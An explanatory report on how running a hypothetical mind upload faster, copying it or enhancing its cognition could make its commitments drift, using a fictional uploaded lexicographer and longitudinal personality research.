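# Running an uploaded person faster, copying them or making them smarter: which most threatens their values?

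## What are the three ways of enhancing an upload, and what counts as value drift?

An upload (or emulation) is a human mind run as software that reproduces the workings of a particular brain. The philosopher David Chalmers describes three ways of making one in *Mind Uploading* (2014). In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of neural behaviour. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach themselves to neurons, learn to mimic them and replace them, until nothing biological remains. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact, but it needs a kind of brain imaging that nobody has. If any of these methods worked perfectly, the upload would be what Chalmers calls a functional isomorph of the brain. Each neuron would have a computational counterpart with the same input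 and output behaviour, so the upload would react as the person would have.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain by any means, while an emulation produces them by running the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it had none. Likewise, a good imitation of a person's devotion to her husband does not show that the devotion is there.

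Brains also rewire themselves as they learn, and Zanichelli and colleagues include this plasticity in what an emulation has to capture. A faithful upload would therefore keep learning, and learning can change what it cares about. An upload that could not learn would keep its values but would be a less faithful copy of the person.

As of September 2026, all this remains hypothetical. Mineault wrote that month in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies". According to Zanichelli and colleagues (2025), the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre.

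This report assumes that uploading works, much as Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)* does. That essay assumes people just like us, except that we can copy them, run them at different speeds and place them in virtual surroundings. It also assumes that they are conscious. Chalmers thinks they probably would be, though he is unsure whether an upload would be the same person as the original or only a kind of digital twin. Either way, we can ask whether the upload's values have changed, for example whether after a century it still loves the person the original loved.

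### One uploaded person, enhanced three ways

Take a fictional lexicographer, Hanne Brandt, who uploads at the age of 54. On that day she has three commitments that she wants to keep:

- **The marriage.** She is loyal to her husband, Joris, who has not uploaded and does not intend to.
- **The honesty rule.** She does not deceive people, even for their own good.
- **The dictionary.** She is compiling the first full dictionary of a dying island dialect, a job that her old teacher began and that she expects to take another twenty years.

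Whoever runs Hanne could make her more capable in several ways. The usual categories, from chapter 3 of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), are speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Bostrom applied them to any very capable system, whether or not it began as a person. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 5* summarises the chapter, and its definitions apply to a single upload with little adjustment.

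Speed enhancement runs the same mind faster and changes nothing else. Subjective time, meaning time as the upload experiences it, is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up factor. In the table, a year is 8,766 hours.

| Speed-up factor | Time outside for one subjective year | Subjective time in an eight-hour day | Subjective time in a calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 11 months | 1,000 years |
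| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 9 years | 10,000 years |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 913 years | 1,000,000 years |

At 1,000 times human speed, Hanne's remaining twenty years on the dictionary take a little over a week of Joris's life. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's illustrations of faster speeds, which mostly agree with this arithmetic. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times human speed, an emulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and five hours would give it about 5.7 subjective years. At a million times, he writes, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours would give it 913 years. His estimate for a friend's dropped teacup is too long. He has it falling for several subjective hours at 10,000 times, but a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would be roughly 75 minutes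 for the emulation.

Collective enhancement means running many coordinated copies of the same mind. Bostrom's category is wider and covers any system of interacting smaller intellects. Such a system does best on work that divides into parts, such as a dictionary, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. Twenty-six copies of Hanne could take a letter each and finish in about nine months at ordinary speed, if the letters were equally long and the copies never had to confer. Extra copies help less when the work is hard to divide. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet, which a person at ten times normal speed does in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side are only a bit faster than one. Groups do sometimes outthink a single person because their members know different things. Fresh copies of Hanne lack this advantage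 because they come from one saved state (a stored snapshot of an upload from which identical copies can start), and they acquire different knowledge only through different experiences.

Quality enhancement changes the mind so that it can think in ways the original could not, however much time it had. Bostrom compares the difference to the gap between humans and other animals, and to the gap between people who have a particular cognitive capacity and people who lack it. A dog given a thousand years still could not follow a proof in geometry. In Hanne's case, an engineer might enlarge her working memory until she could hold every recorded sentence of the dialect in mind at once, and she would notice regularities that no lexicographer could have found. Unlike speeding her up or copying her, this requires changing the design of her mind, which is easier in software because engineers can edit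 a digital mind with little effort and without destroying it.

In practice, the three would probably mix. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually produce the other two, so all three can achieve the same things in the end, even though they differ in what they can achieve directly. A sped-up Hanne, for example, could spend subjective decades learning how to edit herself. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical uploaded human who is powerful through fast, self-modified cognition and disconnected from the rest of humanity. When enhancements are combined like this, it is hard to tell which one changed the person, so it helps to look at each alone first.

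### Commitments, drift and endorsed change

A commitment is a value, loyalty or project that the person held at the time of uploading and wanted to keep. If Hanne also envies a rival lexicographer, that envy is not a commitment, because she would be glad to lose it.

Commitments differ from beliefs, moods and habits. Hanne believes that nobody wrote the dialect down before 1700, but she will gladly change her mind if a letter from 1650 turns up. Her mood is low every February for no reason. She has worked before breakfast for thirty years, and she could stop without feeling that she had let anyone down. But if she stopped caring about Joris, the Hanne of upload day would regard that as a failure, even if the later Hanne did not.

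In a person's mind, values are harder to separate from beliefs and habits. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on whether institutions built on advanced AI could hold their goals fixed for millions of years, observes that humans seem to store their values as a distributed combination of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. If so, Hanne's commitment to her marriage has no separate place in her brain. It consists partly of beliefs (that Joris is kind) and partly of habits (the evening telephone call), and changing enough of them could change the commitment too. Goals also depend on concepts. The honesty rule forbids deceiving people, but Hanne never had to decide whether one copy of her deceives another by keeping quiet. Once she does, the rule may require something new even though its wording stays the same.

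Value drift is change in a person's commitments that the person at the time of uploading would not have endorsed. Endorsed change is change that the earlier self would accept after learning the reasons for it. Suppose Hanne gives up the dictionary because another team has published a better one. The Hanne of upload day might be annoyed to hear this, but she would agree, so the change is endorsed. If Hanne instead gives it up because she has spent forty subjective years among people who find dictionaries ridiculous and has picked up their contempt, the earlier Hanne would be appalled, and the change is drift. A change in conduct that leaves the commitment intact is easy to mistake for either, as when the last speakers die and Hanne stops interviewing and works from recordings.

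This makes the earlier self the judge, so someone has to work out what she would say. *AGI and Lock-in* describes three signs that a mind may have drifted after taking in new information. The essay is mainly about AI systems, but it allows that emulated humans could fill the same role, and each sign has a counterpart in Hanne's case.

1. The original stated her values so clearly that any sensible listener would see the contradiction. Hanne wrote on upload day that she would never lie to Joris about her health, and now she does.
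2. A short and faithful summary of the later self's wishes or reasoning would convince the earlier self that the later one had broken a rule she never wanted broken.
3. The verdict depends on things that ought to be irrelevant by the mind's own standards. Several copies of Hanne hear the same arguments against the honesty rule in different orders, and some of them keep the rule while others drop it.

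These signs do not always agree. The second depends on the earlier Hanne's ability to follow a summary, and a good reason can sound like a bad one to someone who lacks the background. The third does not require her judgment. It detects a mind whose conclusions depend on how things happen to be presented, but it would not flag a change that every copy reached by every route, even one that the earlier Hanne would hate. The definitions above do not settle whether she would then have lost something or only learned something, which is a philosophical question with its own literature.

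They do explain why a person would not want to prevent all change. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that its methods for holding values steady work against every kind of change, including change through reflection and learning, and expresses the hope that many people would welcome that kind. Its extreme case is an institution that stops all philosophical progress for fear of what it might conclude. Hanne could protect the honesty rule by refusing ever to think about ethics again, but she probably didn't want that when she asked to keep it.

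### Where the changes come from

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four typical causes of change in human goals: bodily conditions such as starvation, ageing, social pressure to adopt certain values, and new information or arguments. The essay suggests that people respond to these because it helped their ancestors to do so. An upload inherits these responses along with the rest of the brain, though its circumstances differ.

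Whoever controls an upload's virtual environment can also control its bodily condition. Cold Takes imagines digital people who react to virtual hunger as they would to real hunger, and the controller decides whether they get hungry. Ageing is harder to classify. According to the same essay, digital people need not age, but ageing involves both physical wear and accumulated experience, and software escapes only the wear. A Hanne who never physically ages still accumulates decades of work, quarrels and boredom. Social pressure and new arguments reach an upload much as they reach anyone.

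Three further causes of value change matter for a mind stored as a file. The first is copying or hardware error, in which a fault in storage or computation accidentally alters the mind. Digital error correction should make this extremely rare, but as *AGI and Lock-in* points out, it guarantees only that machines store data and run programs correctly. It does not prevent a correctly running program from learning different values.

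Deliberate editing is another. Hanne herself may do the editing, or whoever controls the hardware may. The edits may even be meant to protect her commitments, since the essay mentions modifying emulations to serve a chosen goal more wholeheartedly and drift less.

Selection, the last of the three, changes the values of a population without changing any individual's values. Suppose half of Hanne's copies still care about the dictionary and half have come to prefer paid translation work. If an employer makes ten new copies of each one that prefers translation and none of the others, over nine tenths of all the copies will prefer translation, though the employer's choice has not changed the values of any of them.

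Each enhancement acts on these seven sources differently.

| Source of change | Speed enhancement | Collective enhancement | Quality enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying or hardware error | More computation per calendar year in which a fault can occur | More copying, and more running minds to go wrong | More complex software may hide a fault |
| Bodily condition | A virtual hunger that lasts one calendar day lasts years | Copies can live under different conditions | An edit may alter appetite or emotion |
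| Ageing, as accumulated experience | Many more subjective years per calendar year | Each copy accumulates years at the ordinary rate | No direct effect |
| Social pressure | People at ordinary speed become slow to answer; other fast minds do not | Copies put pressure on one another | The altered mind may weigh other people's opinions differently |
| New information and argument | More time to think per calendar year | Different copies meet different arguments | Arguments that the original could not follow |
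| Deliberate editing | Not required | Not required, though someone could edit one copy and spare the rest | The enhancement is itself an edit |
| Selection | None while there is only one mind | Possible as soon as copies differ and multiply unequally | None while there is only one mind |

Everything in the speed column could also happen to an ordinary person who lived long enough. Given the same experiences, a fast Hanne thinks exactly what a slow one would, and any shift in her commitments per subjective year is the same. At 1,000 times normal speed, though, she lives through a thousand subjective years for each year that passes for Joris. An edit from the quality column can change Hanne in an afternoon, without her living through any of those years. It may also change commitments that the engineer never meant to touch, because they share machinery with the abilities being improved.

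Copying an upload and speeding her up can produce the same total of subjective life, but speed takes a single mind much further from upload day. Over one calendar year, a thousand copies of Hanne at ordinary speed live through 1,000 subjective years between them, as does a single Hanne running 1,000 times faster. Each copy has had only one year in which to change, and she has 999 near-twins to compare herself with. The fast Hanne has had a thousand years, more than ten times as long as almost any human has lived.

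## How far could one person's commitments move over thousands of subjective years?

### A faster clock by itself changes no thoughts

An emulation runs in steps, each of which computes the simulated brain's next state from its current state and the incoming sensory signals. The speed-up factor determines how much calendar time a step takes, but it isn't part of the calculation. If Hanne runs at 1,000 times human speed and receives the same signals at the same subjective moments, she goes through the same states as she would at ordinary speed. An emulation that includes random noise, like the noise in real neurons, might take a different path each time it runs, but running it faster doesn't make any of those paths more likely.

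A chess program works the same way. If it examines ten million positions before each move, it picks the same move on an old computer as on a new one, but takes longer on the old one. If it instead has a fixed number of seconds per move, it plays better on the new computer because it can examine more positions. Likewise, a fast Hanne can differ from a slow one on a given calendar date only because she has done more thinking or because different things have happened to her.

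Hanne would probably have different experiences if she ran faster. Joris talks at ordinary speed, so she would hear from him less often per subjective year, and this isolation could change her values even though the speed itself does not.

A longer life also leaves more chances for hardware errors. *AGI and Lock-in* describes correcting them by breaking the computation into parts, running each part several times on different hardware, and passing on the most common answer. It notes that the hardware needed to hold the error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so a life a thousand times longer needs only slightly more repetition.

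Drift also depends on the length of the life lived when a mind runs slowly. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports the economist Robin Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest speed at which anyone would bother to run an emulation, about one ten-billionth of human speed. An emulation that had run at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have lived about a year, and should have drifted about as much as a person does in a year.

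### What sixty years of human data show

Psychologists have followed personality traits for longer than they have followed values. A trait is a broad tendency, such as conscientiousness or extraversion, two of the "Big Five" that most questionnaires now measure. To find out how stable a trait is, researchers usually test the same people twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means everyone kept their place relative to the others, and 0 means the first score doesn't help predict the second.

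Roberts and DelVecchio (2000), in *The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age*, collected 3,217 such correlations from 152 studies. For measurements taken 6.7 years apart, the average correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.54 in the college years and 0.64 at age 30, then levelled off at around 0.74 between ages 50 and 70. Hanne, who uploads at 54, would be in the most stable age group. Bleidorn and colleagues (2022), who summarised hundreds of studies in *Personality Stability and Change*, found that personality stabilises earlier, during adolescence and young adulthood.

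The one long study that began with people of about Hanne's age found more stability over thirty years than the correlation of 0.26 we would get by compounding the 0.74. In 1947, 281 middle-aged men took a personality test called the MMPI, and in 1977, at an average age of 77, 99 of the survivors took it again. According to Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, the correlations on its thirteen scales ranged from 0.28 to 0.74. Compounding gives too low a figure partly because it counts measurement error more than once. People answer questionnaires a little differently from one day to the next, which lowers a correlation by about the same proportion whether the interval is a week or thirty years. The figure may also be too low because some of personality lasts.

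Harris and colleagues ran the longest study of this kind. Around 1950, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 pupils, aged about 14, on six characteristics, including perseverance, conscientiousness and stability of moods. In 2013, 174 of them, now about 77, rated themselves on the same six characteristics, and someone who knew them well did the same. None of the positive correlations between the teachers' ratings and the later ones was statistically significant. A more complex model, designed to remove differences between kinds of rater, gave correlations of 0.26 for stability of moods and 0.22 for conscientiousness, though the correlation for conscientiousness fell just short of significance.

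These numbers probably understate how much lasted. When the participants were 77, their ratings of themselves correlated only 0.26 to 0.48 with ratings by people who knew them, so a teacher's ratings from 1950 could hardly be expected to match more closely. In 2019, Rodica Damian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing people's own answers in high school with their answers fifty years later, and found more stability.

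| People followed | Interval | Correlation with earlier self |
|---|---|---|
| 1,110 Mexican-origin adults, median age 38 at the start (Atherton, Sutin and colleagues, 2021) | 12 years | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| 99 middle-aged men (Harris and colleagues' review) | 30 years | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| 799 Hawaiian schoolchildren (same review) | about 40 years | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Harvard alumni from age 22 (same review) | 45 years | 0.19 to 0.38 |
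| 1,795 American high-school students (Damian and colleagues) | 50 years | average 0.31 after correcting for measurement error, 0.23 before |
| 174 Scottish pupils (Harris and colleagues) | 63 years | none significantly above zero; up to 0.26 in the fuller model |

Most of the longest studies start in childhood or adolescence, when people change fastest, so Hanne should be more stable than the bottom rows suggest. But correlations don't measure change that everyone shares. If every upload lost a third of its affection for its spouse, their ranking would stay the same, and the correlation between their earlier and later affection would be 1.

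Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, used eight panel studies of 166,971 people in four countries to estimate how the average person changes between the ages of 15 and 90. Conscientiousness ends up about half a standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), and extraversion about three quarters of one lower. Of the 32 characteristics compared, the importance of religion is probably the closest to a commitment, and it moved least. Counting every yearly rise and fall as movement, it moved 0.97 standard deviations over the 75 years, compared with 1.91 for conscientiousness. This is mildly encouraging, but averages only show change that people share. The average importance of religion could stay still while some people lose their faith and as many others find one.

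The direction of shared change also varies. Bleidorn and colleagues found that people tend to become more mature with age, but in Atherton and colleagues' sample all five traits declined slightly, including conscientiousness and agreeableness.

### Traits are not commitments

Hanne asked to keep a marriage, a rule and a dictionary, none of which is a personality trait. The closest thing to a standard measure of values is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's questionnaire, which covers broad aims such as benevolence, tradition and achievement. Taciano Milfont and colleagues used it to follow New Zealanders for three years, and Michele Vecchione and colleagues used it to follow young Italian adults for eight. In both studies, people largely kept their rankings relative to one another, but eight years is short compared with the periods in the table above.

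Hanne's commitments are also narrower than anything Schwartz measures. She could remain benevolent but stop caring about Joris. Bleidorn and colleagues found that narrow aspects of a trait are less stable than the broad trait, and if commitments behave the same way, the trait data overstate their stability. That isn't certain. *Political Attitudes Develop Independently of Personality Traits* reports that people's politics and personalities change separately. Someone can leave a church or a party and remain just as conscientious.

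People also seem to be poor judges of how much they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson published a study of the personality, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. People of every age said they had changed a lot over the past decade but expected to change relatively little over the next. The researchers called this the end of history illusion.

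It may not be entirely an illusion, for two reasons. People may exaggerate how much they have changed because they misremember what they used to be like. A prediction of no change can also be sensible. If Hanne expects to become either more or less religious but has no idea which, her best guess at her future score is her present score. A researcher who compares the two scores will conclude that she expects to stay the same.

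Wright and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing beliefs with measured change. They asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated the Big Five personality traits among the most stable, well below health and income in expected change, but in the panel data these traits changed about as much as many of the other characteristics. The question was about people in general, though, and someone who misjudges how much others change could still be right about herself. If people also underestimate their own future change, Hanne will tend to ask for weaker safeguards on upload day than she needs.

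### Two models of drift

We need a model of how change accumulates over a thousand years, because extending the trend from a normal lifespan gives implausible results. The average importance of religion rises by 0.35 standard deviations between ages 15 and 90. At that rate, a thousand-year-old would be 4.6 standard deviations more religious than a 15-year-old.

In a random walk, Hanne's attachment to honesty moves a little up or down each year, independently of earlier years, and many of these changes cancel out. The variances of independent changes add, so after *t* years the variance is *t* times that of a single year, and the typical displacement is √*t* times the typical yearly change. If the typical yearly change is 0.1 standard deviations, Hanne has typically moved 0.7 standard deviations after fifty years, 3.2 after a thousand and 10 after ten thousand.

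No one is ten standard deviations from the average in honesty, or in any other trait psychologists measure by questionnaire. So either the influences that change people's traits get weaker over time, or something counteracts them.

The second model includes a pull. It treats a person's score as the sum of two parts. One part never changes, and accounts for a share *S* of the variance between people. The other part accounts for the remaining 1−*S*. Each year it keeps a fraction *a* of its previous value and receives a new random push, just large enough to keep the overall spread between people constant. After *t* years, the changing part has a correlation of *a*^*t* with its starting value, while the fixed part still matches perfectly. The correlation between the person now and the person at the start is therefore

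r(t) = S + (1−S)a^t

Two versions of this model can give similar results over a human lifetime and then diverge. In the first, nothing is permanent (*S* = 0) and everything fades slowly (*a* = 0.98). In the second, 30% is permanent (*S* = 0.3) and the rest fades more than twice as fast (*a* = 0.953). The last column of the table changes the second version so that the 30% halves every 500 years instead of being permanent.

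| Subjective years | S = 0, a = 0.98 | S = 0.3, a = 0.953 | As before, but the 0.3 halves every 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

After fifty years, the first two versions both give about 0.36, close to what Damian and colleagues found. After a thousand years, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.30. If the first is right, Hanne's answers on upload day would predict her answers a thousand years later no better than a stranger's would.

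Careful research could probably tell those two apart, because they differ by about 0.10 at twenty years, but it would need many rounds of testing. *Open SOEP no significant personality change over 12 years* (2019), an analysis of a large German panel, notes that even three rounds are too few to separate the lasting part of personality from the temporary part. It cites a meta-analysis by Anusic and Schimmack, which pooled smaller studies and put the lasting part at about 70% of the reliable variance. But if 70% of personality never changed, the correlation corrected for measurement error could never fall below 0.7, and Damian and colleagues' corrected average after fifty years was 0.31. At least in people first tested when young, much of what looks fixed over a few years is changing slowly.

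The last column shows why better studies wouldn't solve the problem. At fifty years it is within 0.02 of the second column, a difference no realistic study of human beings could detect, yet by year 1,000 most of the supposedly permanent part has gone. Lifespan data can set an upper limit on *S*, defined as the share that never changes, but they can't show that it is above zero.

They do rule out some extremes, since personality isn't fixed at 30 and fifty years don't usually erase it. Beyond that, much depends on whether the pull exists. In the second model, the typical difference between a person's two scores is √(2(1−r)) standard deviations. This is 1.13 after fifty years, and after a thousand it is 1.41 if *S* is 0 and 1.18 if *S* is 0.3. Two people picked at random typically differ by 1.41. So with a pull, Hanne does most of her drifting in the first century and ends up at most as different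 from her original self as two random people are from each other. In a random walk, she keeps drifting and eventually has values that no human has ever had.

The pull may come from temperament, which an upload would keep, but it may also come from a steady job, a familiar town and friends who expect us to behave as usual. Behavioural geneticists attribute most of the rise in stability between childhood and adulthood to people's surroundings, which is worrying for someone whose surroundings are about to change.

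### Some changes cannot be undone

Both models describe scores that can fall and recover, but commitments don't always recover. If Hanne's affection for Joris sinks for a decade and then returns, the correlation will look fine, but she may have divorced him in the meantime. She may have deleted the recordings for the dictionary during a bad year.

With *a* = 0.953, the changing part of Hanne's personality largely renews itself about every 21 years. A human adult gets two or three renewals, while a thousand-year-old has had nearly fifty, each another chance to sink low enough to do something irrevocable. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If Hanne has a 1% chance each year of giving up the honesty rule for good, the rule has a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand. A strong pull back towards her old self reduces this risk only if it also keeps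 her from taking the irrevocable step.

### Do very old minds stop changing?

All these figures rest on the assumption that a 900-year-old mind changes as readily as a 60-year-old one. Hanson (2016) argues otherwise in *The Age of Em*, a detailed forecast of a society of emulations. He writes that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become less flexible as they adapt to particular environments. He expects emulations to become uncompetitive with younger ones within "a subjective few centuries", after which they have to retire. At 1,000 times human speed, Hanne would reach her third subjective century in under four months of Joris's life.

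Lemire (2015) restates the idea as a general law that any software system, including an advanced intelligence, must become less flexible and more fragile over time. The evidence comes mostly from ordinary software. Programmers keep modifying an old program until each new change breaks something, and eventually starting again takes less work. Lemire asks whether the minds of immortal humans would age in the same way.

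If minds stiffened with age, drift would slow down. In the first version of the model, nothing is permanent and 2% fades each year. If that rate instead halves every fifty years, the correlation with the starting self never falls below about 0.23, so growing rigidity can preserve some of the starting self even without a permanent core.

The human evidence only partly supports this. Stability rises with age at first, but it levels off after 50 in Roberts and DelVecchio's data, and much earlier according to Bleidorn and colleagues. Seifert, Rohrer and colleagues (2022), in *The Development of the Rank-Order Stability of the Big Five*, note that several studies found stability falling again in old age, though others did not. A fall might be due to failing health, which an upload would avoid. Either way, nothing in these data suggests that people keep getting more rigid for as long as they live.

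Engineers might also be able to reverse the stiffening. In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, an exchange on a futurist mailing list, one side argues that people have tried to rejuvenate old software by reorganising its code, and that this is very hard and only partly works. The other side replies that a few hundred electrodes can already bypass large parts of the brain and move a limb, so the brain must divide into parts that someone can use without understanding every cell. That argument is reasonable for movement but less convincing for values, which nobody has located in a part that could be bypassed.

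Even if Hanson is right, his claim is mainly about work. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, describes the ageing minds as more fragile and less capable of learning new productive skills. A person who can't learn a new trade can still fall out of love. Fragility could also make drift worse, since old software often runs perfectly until its environment changes and then fails completely. A stiff, three-hundred-year-old Hanne might go on loving Joris but be unable to cope with his death, whereas a younger mind would have adjusted and kept its other commitments.

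### Rigidity may keep the habit and lose the commitment

Hanson expects emulations to form stronger attachments, lie less and become more trusting as they age, which would suit both Hanne's marriage and her honesty rule. But his predictions are about a working population whose typical age is around the peak of productivity, which he puts at 50 or more, not about a mind that has lived a thousand subjective years.

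How rigidity affects a person's commitments depends on what has become rigid. Suppose Hanne at 400 still telephones Joris every evening, asks how he slept and tells him she misses him. If she no longer takes in his answers, she has kept the habit but lost most of its purpose. Joris will keep changing, and staying loyal to him means responding to those changes, which a rigid mind is bad at.

The honesty rule has the same problem. At her speed, live conversation with Joris is tedious, and she could easily have a program play him recorded replies in her voice. Every sentence in the recordings might be true, but she would be deceiving Joris because he would think he was talking to her. A flexible Hanne would notice this, while a rigid one might feel no discomfort because her rule became fixed on the kinds of lie that were possible when she was 54.

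Timing also matters, because rigidity preserves whatever a person values when it sets in. If Hanne takes three centuries to become rigid, her values can drift during that time, and the drifted values are the ones that become fixed. It would then be much harder to talk her out of them. Rigidity would also make it difficult for her to accept changes she would have welcomed on upload day, such as giving up the dictionary because somebody had published a better one.

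Rigidity therefore gives some protection to commitments that consist of doing the same thing in the same circumstances, but few of the commitments people care about stay like that for a thousand years.

### Can a commitment outlast its reasons?

Running a mind faster doesn't give it more room for memories. Grace explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Hanne would therefore have to live for millennia with a memory that evolved for a single lifetime. Giving her a larger memory would be a quality enhancement, which has its own risks.

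Nobody knows what a person would remember after a thousand years, but it would probably include little from the beginning. Hanne's 54 years before uploading would by then be about the first 5% of her life, and people of 80 already remember very little of most years.

A person can forget the reason for a commitment and still keep it. If a person's values have no single place in the mind, as *AGI and Lock-in* suggests, then no commitment depends on a single memory. Most people who hate lying couldn't say when they started to. But forgetting the reason makes a person less able to apply the commitment, defend it, and know when to give it up.

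Say that Hanne took up the honesty rule at 19, after doctors hid her mother's diagnosis from the family out of kindness. If she forgets this, she can still work out why lying is usually wrong, since anyone who thinks about it can find the general reasons. She might have more trouble working out why she shouldn't deceive people for their own good, which is what the episode taught her and which many thoughtful people disagree with. The first time someone makes a clever case for a kind lie, she will have no answer ready.

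The marriage is more vulnerable because her reasons for it come from particular events. She can't work out by reflection alone why she loves Joris rather than some other decent man. If she forgets the winter when he nursed her through pneumonia and the flat where they were poor together, she may still feel warmly towards him, or she may stay out of duty. Hanne on the day of her upload probably wouldn't accept duty as a substitute.

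Forgetting is as likely to make Hanne work on the dictionary for too long as to make her abandon it too soon. If she remembers why she began it, she will know what to do when another team publishes a better one or the dialect's speakers ask her to stop. If she remembers only that she must finish, she may carry on for centuries, technically keeping a commitment that her earlier self would have released her from.

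Hanson expects emulations to save audio-visual recordings of their lives. These would help Hanne, who could watch the winter of the pneumonia whenever she liked. She would learn what happened, but it might feel like learning about a stranger, and after enough viewings she might remember the recording better than the event.

Written explanations have a different limit. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that nobody can now determine what the Bible's authors would have thought about moral dilemmas raised by new technology, because they didn't record their views in enough detail. A letter from Hanne to her later selves would have the same problem. She could write ten pages on why she never deceives Joris without mentioning recorded replies, because at 54 it hadn't occurred to her that she would want them. Derek Parfit's work on personal identity bears on whether the letter's reader would still be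 Hanne, but either way the reader would have to guess what Hanne at 54 would have thought of recorded replies.

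## Does a fast mind lose the people who keep its commitments steady?

Unlike a letter, Joris can answer questions. He has known Hanne for decades and could probably tell her what she used to think about something like recorded replies. But if Hanne runs at 1,000 times human speed and Joris takes one minute to answer a message, she waits almost 17 subjective hours. If he has just gone to bed, his eight hours of sleep last about 11 months for her.

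Suppose Hanne and Joris talk on the telephone for twenty minutes every evening. For Hanne, the calls are about two years and nine months apart, and their wedding anniversaries are a thousand years apart. If she keeps running at full speed during a call, it lasts two weeks for her, and she spends most of that time waiting for Joris to finish his sentences.

### Why fast minds have to live close together

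These delays come from Joris's brain, so a better connection wouldn't shorten them. Distance adds another delay, which affects even people who run at Hanne's speed.

Hanson writes that emulations can meet well in virtual reality when the signal delay is shorter than their reaction time, so those running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in 0.0001 seconds, which feels like 0.1 seconds to them, about the fastest people can react. If Hanne's friend were much further away, his face would respond to her jokes noticeably late. The maximum distance shrinks in proportion to the emulations' speed, to 1.5 kilometres at 10,000 times human speed and 15 metres at a million times.

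People tolerate longer delays when they only want to talk. In *Upload/Download*, a contribution to a futurist mailing list, Keith Henson (2024) allows two subjective seconds for a signal's round trip, so minds running at a million times human speed could be up to 300 metres apart. He imagines these minds covering a sphere 300 metres wide in the deep ocean, where the water would cool them, and calculates that 28 million could fit. At a hundred million times human speed, the sphere would have to be much smaller and could hold only 2,800.

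So at 1,000 times human speed, Hanne could have plenty of company, but she would lose particular people, including Joris, the last speakers of the dialect, and any friends who had uploaded but chosen another speed. Hanson expects emulations to cluster at certain speeds, each about eight times the next, and to visit other "speed cultures" as exotic destinations. He suggests some couples might run at different speeds. A marriage could probably survive a gap of eight, since the slower partner's night would last less than three days for the faster one.

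### What other people do for a commitment

People keep many of their commitments partly because others expect them to. Joris waits for the telephone to ring in the evening and is hurt if it doesn't. A colleague asks how the letter K is coming along. Hanne tells a small lie at dinner, and her sister gives her a look. Illnesses, funerals and holidays also make people act on loyalties they might not think about for months.

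At ordinary speed, something like this happens to Hanne every few days. At 1,000 times human speed, the same events are years apart for her, long enough to get used to living without them. Her fast neighbours have expectations of her too, and most of them have never met Joris. If familiar surroundings help keep personality stable, then speeding up weakens their influence and replaces it with pressure towards whatever the neighbours admire.

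On the other hand, slow people are very good at noticing how a fast mind has changed. Hanne lives a subjective century in about five weeks of Joris's life, so he hardly changes while she does. If on Friday she expresses an opinion that would have shocked her on Monday, he will notice, although eleven years have passed for her. A couple who both lived through those eleven years might change in the same way without either of them noticing.

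Joris would find it harder to change her mind. He has twenty minutes to object to an opinion she has held for years and defended against people cleverer than he is. She may listen politely without taking him seriously, and then spend almost three years among people who agree with her.

### What isolation has done to space crews

Nobody has lived at 1,000 times human speed, so the closest evidence comes from people who spent months away from almost everyone they knew. Space crews are the most useful example because psychologists have measured their values as well as their moods.

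*Personal values and crew compatibility* (Sandal, Bye and van de Vijver, 2011) studied a crew of six during a 105-day simulated space mission. The crew's values didn't become significantly more alike, and if anything tended to diverge. The researchers also found no evidence of groupthink, in which members of a close group agree too readily and stop criticising one another. In the last 35 days, when the crew members had more freedom to run things themselves, they attributed more tension to differences over hedonism, benevolence and tradition.

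This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects an isolated group's opinions to converge. But with six people, only a large change would be statistically significant. The comparison also misses any change that the whole crew shared, as do the correlations in the long personality studies.

Other studies of this kind are small too. Sandal, Smith and colleagues, in *Personal values and crew dynamics during long duration space missions*, combined data from twelve cosmonauts on the International Space Station with data from two simulations, each with six crew members. *Value dynamics and interpersonal tension among astronauts during International Space Station missions* describes how the measurement works. Twelve men aged 40 to 54, who spent between 168 and 215 days on the station, read 21 short portraits of people with different aims and rated how closely each one resembled them. Repeated ratings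 could show that an astronaut had come to value independence more, but not whether he still loved his wife. Station crews can also telephone people at home, who live at the same speed as they do.

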